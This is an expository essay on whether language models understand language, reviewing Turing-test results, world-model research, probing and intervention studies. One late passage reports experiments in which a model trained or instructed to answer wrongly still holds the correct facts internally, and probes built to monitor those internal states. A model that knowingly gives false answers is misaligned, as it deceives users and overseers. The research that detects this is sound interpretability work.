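The gap between ELIZA and GPT-4.5 with the persona counts against the idea that readers supply everything, since the same group of judges assessed both. But the gap doesn't show what the judges were responding to. ELIZA, a set of rules from the 1960s, did about as well as GPT-4o, which is far better at conversation by ordinary standards. Many of the judges who picked ELIZA as the human did so because it didn't match their idea of an AI, including one who wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

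The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing any of its weights. It is hard to believe that a change in style, such as dropping full stops, doubled the model's understanding. The human participants presumably understood the conversations, yet they won only 27% of their games against the model with the persona.

Few judges tested whether their partner was following the conversation. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts concerned style, such as a typo. They rarely said something strange to see how their partner would react, though they were more accurate when they did. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence.

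In "Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test", Jones and Bergen resist the conclusion that GPT-4.5 won by superficial tricks. They argue that small slips can make a machine lose, but that to win it has to seem more human than a real person. This argument would be more persuasive if the conversations had been longer. The median game had eight messages, and a partner who writes a few words at a time has little opportunity to contradict itself.

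### How much a reply should count

A reply is evidence of understanding to the extent that a system with understanding would be more likely to produce it than a system without. Probability theory makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(reply given understanding) / P(reply given none)

The prior and posterior odds are the odds that the system understands, judged before and after seeing the reply. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

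Suppose someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a chatbot understands language types "Hi, how are you?" and it answers "Fine, thanks! And you?" A system that understood the greeting might reply like that 95% of the time, and one that didn't might do so 90% of the time, since a single rule is enough to produce the reply. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.264 and the probability to 21%. A thousand friendly greetings would add little more evidence, because the rule that produced the first reply would produce them all. Polished wording also adds little, because fine-tuning rewards it whether or not the system understands.

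Now suppose a user mentions giving her only umbrella to her brother. A few messages later she writes that it is pouring and asks what to take for the walk to the station. Her earlier message implies that she has no umbrella, though she never said so. Rain and umbrellas often appear together in text, so a system that relied on this association would tell her to take her umbrella. The chatbot suggests a raincoat, because her brother has the umbrella. If a system that understood would give such an answer 80% of the time and one that didn't would give it 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 8. The odds that the chatbot understands rise from 0.25 to 2, a probability of 67%. If it had not given such an answer, the ratio would have been 0.20 / 0.90, and the probability would have dropped to about 5%.

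Most of the disagreement is about the 10% chance that a system without understanding would answer correctly. A critic might suspect that the training text contains many similar puzzles, or that the words "gave" and "only" are enough to steer the model away from umbrellas. If a system without understanding would answer correctly half the time, the ratio falls to 1.6 and the probability of understanding rises only to 29%. Block's machine is the extreme case, because it would give every reply as often as a system that understood. The ratio would then always be 1, and no conversation could count as evidence. It is reasonable to give that machine almost no probability in advance because its table would have to be so large. A large set of shallow rules deserves more, since ELIZA could handle greetings and small talk well with only a small set.

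Asking more questions helps only if they would expose different shortcuts. If two correct answers about an umbrella each have a likelihood ratio of 8, the ratios can be multiplied to 64, raising the probability of understanding from 20% to 94%, only if a system without understanding that got the first answer right would be no more likely to get the second one right. It would be much more likely to do so if the same trick worked on both questions. A better second question keeps nearly all the words but changes the situation. The user again gives her only umbrella to her brother, but this time he brings it back before the rain starts. She should now take the umbrella, and a system that advises against taking one whenever somebody has given one away will get this wrong.

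## Does predicting text well require a model of what it describes?

How strongly the umbrella answer counts as evidence of understanding depends on how often a system without understanding would get it right. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that getting it right without understanding becomes less likely as a system gets better at predicting text. He made the argument in a conversation with Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, a day after GPT-4's launch in March 2023, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener*.

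Sutskever asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with many characters and a trail of clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to reveal the culprit, and the next word is a name. Anyone who can predict that word has presumably solved the crime. In the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he calls text "a projection of the world" and argues that a network that captures the statistics of text really well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, likewise argues that predicting the next word well requires understanding the words before it.

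Predicting a text can even be harder than writing it. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors who keep notes on a new disease they don't understand. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctors only have to write down what they see. A network that has to predict the fever from the bats and the cough needs to learn something about the disease.

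### The missing premise

The argument works only if a network cannot predict equally well by simpler means. Suppose the novel has five suspects and is 100,000 tokens long. A network that gives each suspect a probability of 20% receives a penalty of 1.61 on the culprit's name (the negative natural logarithm of 0.2), while one that has solved the crime receives almost none. Averaged over the whole novel, the difference is 0.000016 per token. A network could also reduce its penalty without solving the crime by favouring the least suspicious guest, who is often the culprit in such novels. Training therefore rewards solving the crime only slightly, unless the same ability improves predictions in many other places.

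Sutskever's argument has a mathematical version for simple worlds. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street map. They prove that if a network gives a real chance to all the legal next moves, and to no others, after every valid sequence of moves, then it can generate exactly the sequences the world allows. They call this recovering the world model.

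The proof requires perfect prediction, and near-perfect prediction can be very weak evidence of a model of what the text describes. In one example, two players drop disks into a grid with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, until the grid is full. A program that ignores the game so far and picks a column at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is seldom full.

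Even perfect prediction would not establish what is inside the network. "Recovering the world model" is defined here by the sequences a network can generate, so Block's impossibly large table of conversations would also meet that definition.

### Skills in new combinations

A network's average penalty also hides how much it still gets wrong. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, divide the penalty into two parts. One is the uncertainty that no predictor can remove, because a writer can continue most sentences in several ways. The other, the excess, comes from the gap between the network's probabilities and the true ones. They use a formula fitted to a family of models called Chinchilla, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens:

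penalty = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For a model with as many weights and training tokens as GPT-3, this gives 1.61 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 1.92. GPT-3 had a different design, so the figure is only an illustration. Using ten times as many weights and tokens would lower the total by only 8%, but it would cut the excess over 1.61 almost in half.

Arora and Goyal think the excess consists largely of misunderstandings. Their example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." People know that "they" refers to the councilmen. If a network is asked who feared violence and gives each group a probability of 50%, its excess is 0.69.

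In their theory, understanding a passage means answering multiple-choice questions about it, which takes several skills at once, such as working out pronouns and knowing what a permit is. They assume that each passage calls for a random set of skills and that wrong answers rise and fall with the excess. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose a network fails on 10% of passages. Since each passage needs a random set of skills, the failures can't all be concentrated on a large share of the skills. The network must be fairly good at most of them.
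2. Join the passages in pairs. At most 20% of the pairs contain a failure.
3. Make the network and its training data ten times larger, which halves the failures to 5% of passages. Now at most 10% of the pairs contain one.
4. That is the rate the smaller network had for single passages, so the larger network is as good at most pairs of skills as the smaller one was at most single skills.

Another tenfold increase extends this to four skills at once, and a third increase extends it to eight. With 10,000 skills there are 10^32 ways to pick eight in order, whereas Arora and Goyal put the training text of a large model at about 10^13 tokens. Even if a new combination began at every token, the text would contain only one in 10^19 of them. A network that handles most combinations of eight skills must therefore handle many that did not appear in its training text.

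The weak point in Arora and Goyal's theory is its assumption that better prediction means fewer wrong answers about what a text means, since that is much of what critics dispute. They prove that suitable questions exist, but the questions in their proof are only about which of two lists the next word is on. The theory also deliberately leaves out how a network works inside. If it is right, good prediction leads to competence with new combinations of skills, whatever the mechanism.

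### The Skill-Mix test

Arora and Goyal then joined a team that tested real chatbots in *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). The team listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. For each test, a program picks a topic and a few skills at random. The chatbot has to write a short passage on the topic that uses all the skills in fewer sentences than there are skills.

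In one test, GPT-4 had to write about duelling using a metaphor, everyday physics, a statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is true of most members of a group) and self-serving bias. It wrote as a renowned duellist whose victory in a "dance with steel" is as certain as an object's fall. The duellist claims to be nimble, like most duellists of such renown, and says that only uneven ground could cause a defeat. GPT-4 cut its first version from four sentences to three when asked to check its answer.

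GPT-4 also graded the passages, and the researchers checked samples of its marks. The table gives the share of combinations for which a model earned full marks in at least one of three attempts. It covers the strictest version of the test, which leaves out the 17 most common skills and gives no credit for a skill that the passage names.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
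|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 22% | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

These results are for models from 2023, but they still matter for the question of whether GPT-4 could have copied its answers. The strict version has 84 skills and 100 topics, giving about 41 billion combinations of six skills and a topic. Yu and colleagues compared this with RedPajama, a public collection of training text with up to 50 billion sentences. By that count alone, RedPajama could contain every combination.

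It almost certainly doesn't, because the skills and topics are rare. On average, a skill appears in at most 1.44% of short passages and a topic in at most 0.22%. If they occur independently of one another, the expected number of passages with a given combination of six skills and a topic is at most:

0.0144^6 × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.001

The training text should contain at most about one in 1,000 of these combinations of skills, yet GPT-4 succeeded with about 80 in 1,000. With five skills, the text could contain up to 70 in 1,000, and GPT-4 succeeded with 120, so at least 50 of those 120 were new. With four skills, the expected number of passages per combination is above four, so GPT-4 could have seen every combination.

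The calculation relies on RedPajama as a substitute for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published. Skills may also tend to occur together, and the team could check their independence only for pairs. The grading was uncertain too. When five language researchers marked some of the passages, their marks differed from one another by more than their average differed from GPT-4's. The margin is wide enough to allow for considerable error with six skills, but not with five.

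Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* quotes Hinton as saying that the work shows that GPT-4 is "much more than a mere stochastic parrot". Bubeck, who led the "Sparks" study, agreed that such models can't just be mimicking their training data. Arora added that the work is about originality, not accuracy.

Hinton's verdict is right if a parrot is something that repeats whole passages. But Bender and her colleagues wrote of "stitching together" pieces, and a passage can be new even if each of its sentences follows a familiar pattern. The duelling passage nearly gives each skill its own sentence. The sentence limit forces some skills to share a sentence, and the passage has to make sense, but a large stock of patterns might still be enough to meet both requirements some of the time.

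### Proofs that a computer can check

Whoever grades a Skill-Mix passage has to judge whether it makes sense, and may be generous. Checking a proof in a language such as Lean doesn't require that judgment. The author writes the theorem and every step of its proof as code, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If a single step does not, the program rejects the proof, however elegant or confident the wording.

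In 2026, language models proved theorems that had been open for decades, and many of these proofs passed this kind of check. People still have to confirm that the code states the theorem they had in mind. Apart from that, the proofs' correctness can't depend on a reader's generous interpretation, the way much of ELIZA's apparent insight did. The models also couldn't have copied the proofs, because nobody had found any. Long proofs also require the kind of consistency that ChatGPT Voice failed to maintain for seven turns of a guessing game.

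The proofs show that the newer models are highly competent at mathematics, but not how the networks are organised inside, because the checker examines only the finished proof. A developer can have a model make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. The checker's verdicts can also serve as a reward in training, which supplies the "source of truth" that OpenAI lacked when it trained ChatGPT. Either way, the network might rely on a few general principles or on an enormous collection of separate techniques, each good for one kind of step. Proofs also don't involve a second speaker, so success at them is only indirect evidence about conversation.

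### Taxi routes and street maps

Small networks allow a more direct test, because researchers know exactly what world the training sequences came from. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". The networks received only these sequences, not the true map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

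One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some variation (as if traffic had changed the travel times), and a third from random wandering. Judged by their predictions, all three had learned the city, since they chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. On new trips, 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated different routes to the same intersection as ending in the same place. If two such routes also have the same destination, they should allow the same continuations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 on this test and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The street map the researchers drew from the random-walk network's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across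 other streets. When they added mistakes at the same rate to routes from the true map, the resulting map looked far more like Manhattan, so scattered mistakes could not explain the flaws in the network's map.

A driver with a map can find another way after a detour, but the shortest-route network often could not. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%.

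Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks were very far from recovering the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal states of the same three networks and found that one of them, the random-walk network, did contain an accurate map. From its internal states they could read the taxi's current intersection, with at least 90% accuracy for nearly every intersection in the city. They could also read which intersection the next turn would lead to.

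Beckmann and colleagues showed that the network used this information by changing its internal state. When a taxi was one turn from its destination, they altered the state to represent a different neighbouring intersection. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that would have been right from the new intersection. Swapping in a random intersection had this effect only 8% of the time.

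The errors arose when the network lost track of its location. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in the same set of numbers. On long, unusual trips, the pattern for the current intersection weakens, and another can become stronger. The network may then output a turn that exists at that other intersection but not at the current one. Strengthening the correct pattern after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

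The other two networks had no such map. The table combines measurements from both studies.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersection read correctly | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 12.7% | 23.5% | 8% |
| Shortest, with variation | about 100% | 17.1% | 12.2% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% | 100% |

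This is a very clean counterexample to the missing premise. The three networks are almost equally good at predicting a legal turn, but only the one trained on random walks has a good map. The best routes show few of the ways in which streets connect. The networks trained on such routes did represent the direction of the destination and used it to steer, which together with familiar stretches of road may have been enough. The random walks went everywhere, which apparently made a map useful enough to learn.

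The two studies also show that a network's errors don't reliably reveal what it lacks. Vafa and colleagues inferred from the random-walk network's mistakes that its map was incoherent, but the map turned out to be good.

### Orbits without gravity

Sutskever spoke of representing the process that produced the text. Gravity is the process that produces planets' positions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

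The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of their distance. To test whether the network was more like Kepler or Newton, the researchers trained it further on examples of the force on a planet, then had it predict the force elsewhere. If its internal states already held masses and distances in a usable form, a few examples should have been enough.

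The predicted forces were poor. The researchers then had a program search for the formula that best fitted the predictions. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The test was fair, because a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

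The simulation ignored the pull between planets, so each one followed a fixed ellipse around its sun. The network could simply continue the ellipse without representing force. It would still have a model of something in the world, but a shallower one than a model of the process that produced the data. Similarly, a network trained on conversations might capture the usual pattern of a complaint or an apology without representing what the people involved want.

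Vafa and colleagues suggest that their networks keep only the information they need to predict the next token. In Othello, for example, a network often got the board wrong but the list of legal moves right. The taxi study weakens this as evidence against an internal model, because the random-walk network also gave similar internal states to intersections with the same legal turns, yet still told them apart. The orbit test measures how a network adapts to a new task. The researchers did not search the network's internal states for masses or forces, so they could have missed a representation that further training failed to use.

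### The same picture from different networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that give the same output for every possible input. Each takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so running it on all points draws a picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other to reproduce the same skull in the usual way, starting from random weights and adjusting them to reduce error.

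The inputs are points in a picture, so each unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early and carried through the layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units formed a patchwork that became symmetrical only at the output. Adjusting one weight in the Picbreeder network changed the height of the mouth, and adjusting another made the skull wink. Adjusting single weights in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

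Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, here the symmetry, with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because mechanisms that ought to be separate interfere with each other. They suspect that large language models have the same problem, and offer an example from GPT-3. Asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, GPT-3 answered 9 in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it incorrectly answered 10 every time.

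The skulls prove that output does not determine internal organisation, because the two networks draw the same picture but are organised differently. It is much less clear how common fractured organisation is in language models. Two sums are weak evidence, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such signs can fade in larger models, though they add that the fracture might remain underneath. Learning to draw a single picture also puts little pressure on a network to reuse mechanisms. A language model has to handle far more text than it could store, which ought to favour mechanisms that work for both pencils and geese.

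### From small networks to chatbots

The small networks are counterexamples to the claim that excellent prediction always requires a model of what produced the data. They can't show how often a chatbot predicts text without such a model, because its training data is so different. A taxi sequence contains only turns, while text about Manhattan includes directions, histories, novels and complaints about traffic, and a shortcut that predicts one of these well will often fail on another. Text also states many of the regularities outright. The orbit network could learn about gravity only from positions, whereas a language model's training text includes Newton's law many times.

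A language model that has read a physical law may still fail to apply it. In a small additional test, Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, and asked them to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models had to recognise the problem before they could apply the law.

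In 2024, Vafa and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on puzzles about assigning three people to three seats. It solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But if two sets of clues leave the same arrangements possible, a consistent model should allow the same further clues after each, and GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this test. So this kind of inconsistency can occur in large language models as well as toy networks. However, GPT-4 is now an old model, and the random-walk taxi network shows that a model can have a good internal map and still score low on this kind of test.

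Size alone doesn't remove the problem. Among the taxi networks that Beckmann and colleagues studied, a narrower one trained on random walks completed 77.5% of its trips under hostile detours, against 63.1% for the larger one, because it lost track of its position less often. Training data mattered more than size. A chatbot is therefore more likely to have a usable model of things that its training text describes from many angles, such as who has the umbrella after somebody gives it away, than of things that appear in only one kind of text.

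## Do internal states track the situation a text describes?

Who has the umbrella can change from one message to the next. To test whether a language model records such facts, researchers can read and change its internal states, as they did with the random-walk taxi network.

### Reading and changing internal states

Suppose a text describes a chest with a key in it and continues, "You pick up the key." The chest is now empty, although the text doesn't say so. To test whether a network's internal states carry this fact, researchers build a probe:

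1. They collect many texts about chests and label each one according to whether the chest is empty at the end.
2. They run the network on every text, without changing its weights, and record the internal state at a chosen layer and word.
3. They train a small classifier to predict the label from the recorded numbers.
4. They test the classifier on texts that they kept out of its training.

The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each number x in the internal state by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and answers "empty" if the total is above zero:

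score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A high score on the test can be misleading. Internal states also carry traces of the words themselves, so a powerful probe could learn to work out from "pick up" and "key" that the chest is empty. The probe would then be tracking the situation instead of the network. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, and they run the same probe on an untrained network with random weights, whose states still carry traces of the words. They also compare the probe's score with that of simple guesses, such as that nothing has changed since the start of the text. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which the probe has to learn labels of the same form that are unrelated to the property in question. If the probe does equally well on those, its score reflects its own ability to learn.

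A probe that passes these checks shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by intervening. They change the internal state so that it represents a chest with the key still inside, let the network finish its computation, and compare the output with their prediction. They can also make an unrelated change of similar size to check that the effect doesn't come from disturbing the network in general.

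Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from asking the model what is in the chest, but a right answer could come from memory or a shortcut. Representational evidence comes from probes, and causal evidence, which they call mechanistic, comes from interventions. They consider causal evidence the strongest, but it is scarce because it requires access to a model's weights, which limits most of this research to small models and narrow tasks.

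### The key and the chest

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) reports an early test of what Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding. One of its examples involves a chest with only one thing in it. Once somebody has taken that thing out, a sentence about taking an apple out of the chest no longer fits. A network that reliably avoids such sentences needs some way of tracking that the chest is now empty, even though the text doesn't say so.

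Li and colleagues borrowed the concept of an information state from linguistics to describe what a network would have to represent. A situation specifies what is true of every object, and an information state is the set of all situations compatible with the text so far. For example, the statements "the key is in the chest", "the apple is in the chest" and "somebody has eaten the apple" allow at most eight combinations of true and false. The sentence "The only thing in the chest is an old key" leaves two of these, which differ only in whether somebody has eaten the apple, so the first statement is labeled true, the second false and the third unknown. The probe was meant to recover these labels from the network.

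The team studied BART and T5, two language models with 139 million and 220 million weights. Both have an encoder, a part that reads the whole text at once, so the internal state at an early word can reflect what happens later. In GPT-style networks, attention only reaches back to earlier tokens. The team trained both models further on two kinds of text. Each Alchemy text lists the contents of seven beakers, then gives human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing the coloured liquids in them. The TextWorld texts are transcripts of simple adventure games with rooms, doors and chests.

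The researchers then froze the model's weights and trained a linear probe on its internal states. In Alchemy, the probe was trained to predict a beaker's contents after all the instructions, using only the internal states at the words that first described that beaker, such as "the first beaker has 2 green". An object counted as correct only if every predicted statement about it was correct, and a whole predicted state counted as correct only if every object in it was correct.

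| Method | Alchemy: beakers | Alchemy: whole states | TextWorld: objects | TextWorld: whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assume no change | 62.7% | 0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most common outcome | 32.4% | 0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

In Alchemy, 75% is a more meaningful improvement than it looks over the 62.7% for assuming no change, because that assumption is wrong about the 37.3% of beakers that did change, which are the ones that require tracking. The probe on BART gave the correct new contents for 55% of the changed beakers. Some of these correct answers were probably due to a bias toward "empty", since 63% of the probe's mistakes consisted of calling a beaker empty when it wasn't. The internal record of the situation seems to depend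 mainly on ordinary pretraining, since a network trained only on Alchemy texts scored 62.8%, whereas T5 scored 74.1% before any training on Alchemy.

The low figures for whole states are weaker evidence against tracking than they seem. If a probe has a 75.5% chance of being right about each beaker, and its errors are independent, it will get all seven right in 0.755^7 = 14% of cases, which is almost exactly the result for T5. The probe was therefore making scattered mistakes about individual beakers rather than losing track of the whole situation in the other 86% of cases. The same calculation gives 13% for BART, so its actual 7.6% is somewhat worse than independent errors would produce.

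The linear probe also missed some of the information in BART's internal states. A full decoder, a much more powerful network trained to read those states, recovered 53.5% of the whole states in Alchemy, compared with 0% when it read a network with random weights. A decoder this powerful may do part of the tracking itself. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026), which reconstructs the situation after every sentence of a story, separates what a decoder can read from a single internal state from what it infers by combining several sentences.

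Even on the generous reading, BART did poorly on a task that most people would find very simple. The linear probe got 11% of beakers wrong after one instruction and 33% after four. A chatbot rarely needs the whole situation at once in a conversation, so the figures for single objects are more relevant, but errors that grow with each change would soon matter.

Li and colleagues also ran an intervention on Alchemy. They wrote two texts with the same opening, one ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other with an instruction to drain the second. In the internal states for the first text, they replaced those at the description of the second beaker with the corresponding states from the second text. The combined states should then represent both beakers as empty, which neither text had described. The network then had to write the next instruction, which should not involve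 either beaker. T5's instructions met this condition 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the two original sets of states. For BART the figures were 58%, 20% and 16%.

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), a thesis that evaluated such models by their predictions, concluded that they either fail to capture the state of the world or fail to use it. The intervention is evidence against the claim that they don't use it at all. A weaker version of the criticism could still be true, because BART still wrote an unsuitable instruction in 42% of cases. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether such errors came from a faulty record or from failing to apply a correct one.

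### A board that the network never saw

Board games allow a more exact test, because a list of moves determines the position completely. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, but the list of moves records only where the players put new discs.

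In *Emergent world representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received each move only as one of 60 tokens, with no indication of which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before. To rule out memorization, the team trained another copy after leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate on ordinary test games was still only 0.02%.

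The first attempt to find the board inside the network used linear probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. These probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, only a little better than probes on a network with random weights. A probe with one extra layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on random weights.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why linear probes failed to identify discs as black or white. At each turn, the network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" with every move. A linear probe cannot undo this switching. When the researchers used the categories "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time. A probe can therefore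 fail because researchers chose the wrong categories, even when the network represents the information they are looking for.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested these probes against stricter baselines. The linear probe for black and white was 74.5% accurate, but knowing which squares had been played was enough to reach that accuracy. The probe for "mine" and "yours" beat the strictest baseline, closing 92% of the gap between that baseline and the best attainable score.

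The network also uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. Both teams changed the internal state to flip the colour of one disc, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the change, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors, counting illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The original team's method reduced this to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues reduced it to 0.10 simply by adding the pattern for "mine" or "yours" to the internal state. The method worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, which the network could not have memorized.

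A remaining objection is that the network may rely on many local rules and have no general grasp of the game. One rule might be that if I play C4 while my opponent holds D4 and I hold E4, D4 becomes mine. Freeborn similarly proposes that competence in deep learning generally is spread over fragments, each reliable in its own area. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for such rules in the network's individual units.

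The objection could mean that the rules lead straight from past moves to legal next moves. In that case, changing the network's record of the board should have had no effect, but it did. The objection could also mean that the network uses the rules to work out the board. The network would then still have a record of the board and use it, although that record might be wrong in positions the rules don't cover.

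Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network uses both an internal representation of the board and a shortcut. From about the middle of the game, the network often arrived at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. A shortcut that doesn't need the whole board could be enough then, because each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. Yet changing the internal representation of the board still changed the predictions in late positions.

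Othello-GPT has to work out each board position afresh from the list of moves. It has eight layers, too few to update the board one move at a time over a game of up to 60 moves.

The finding does not seem limited to one small network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of model, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello and found support for an internal board using a method that does not rely on probes. *MetaOthello* (2026) notes that researchers have found similar representations in networks trained on chess. But a game is an unusually favourable case, because every token changes the board and predicting legal moves depends on little besides the state of the board.

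### A correct record and a wrong answer

Following a conversation depends largely on connecting the right facts with the right people. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, using Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text described two people, giving each a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

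For a text such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", the method has two steps:

1. Simple probes find the words that matter, here two names and two countries.
2. A measure of similarity pairs them up. The internal states at "Alice" and "Laos" share a pattern that the states at "Alice" and "Peru" do not.

This shared pattern takes up only about 50 of the 5,120 dimensions of an internal state. When the researchers swapped it between two people's names, the network answered questions as if those people had swapped countries. The pattern therefore helps determine the answers.

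Feng and colleagues built their probes from simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and their Spanish translations. They compared the facts the probes recovered with the facts the model gave when asked. They scored each list by dividing the number of facts it shared with the correct list by the number of facts in either list. A list of six facts with five right scores 5/7, or 0.71. When the team replaced the shared pattern with a random part of the internal state, the score on template sentences fell to 0.33, which is what a list gets if half of its facts belong to the wrong person.

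| Text | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences, told to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

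For the middle rows, the researchers put "Always answer the opposite." before the text. The answers became much worse, but the probes recovered almost exactly the same facts as before. The model was following an instruction, and avoiding the right answer can require working it out first, so the worse answers are not really a failure of understanding.

The last row shows a model that the researchers had trained to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. It no longer gave any correct facts about them, yet the probes still recovered most of the correct facts. However, the share of Spanish stories for which the probes got all six facts right fell from 26% to 9%.

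A third test used texts that stated the gender of people in various occupations, sometimes contrary to gender stereotypes. The model often gave the stereotypical answer anyway. Its internal record of gender was also biased, though less than its answers. So some of the errors arose when the model connected the person with a gender, and others when it used that connection to answer.

A wrong reply is weak evidence that a model has lost track of the situation. To find out whether it has, researchers have to examine the model's internal record of the situation. In these texts, however, the situation never changed; nobody moved from Laos to Peru, for example. With three people, the similarity measure also no longer clearly distinguished the second from the third.

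### How larger models handle changes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined how models handle texts in which the situation changes. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, describes people putting objects in, taking them out and moving them, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Most of the analysis was of CodeLlama-13B, a model trained heavily on computer code, with further tests on Llama 3.1 70B.

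The researchers trained two sets of linear probes on the internal state at the last word. The first set predicted the location of each object across all the boxes. For objects that the text had mentioned, it was right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The second set predicted only whether an object was in the box that the sentence was about, and it was right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

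Tang and colleagues conclude that when the last sentence names a box, the model gathers the relevant facts from across the text at the same time, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes. Probes for a box's earlier contents did not peak in earlier layers, so the model also doesn't work through the changes in order from layer to layer.

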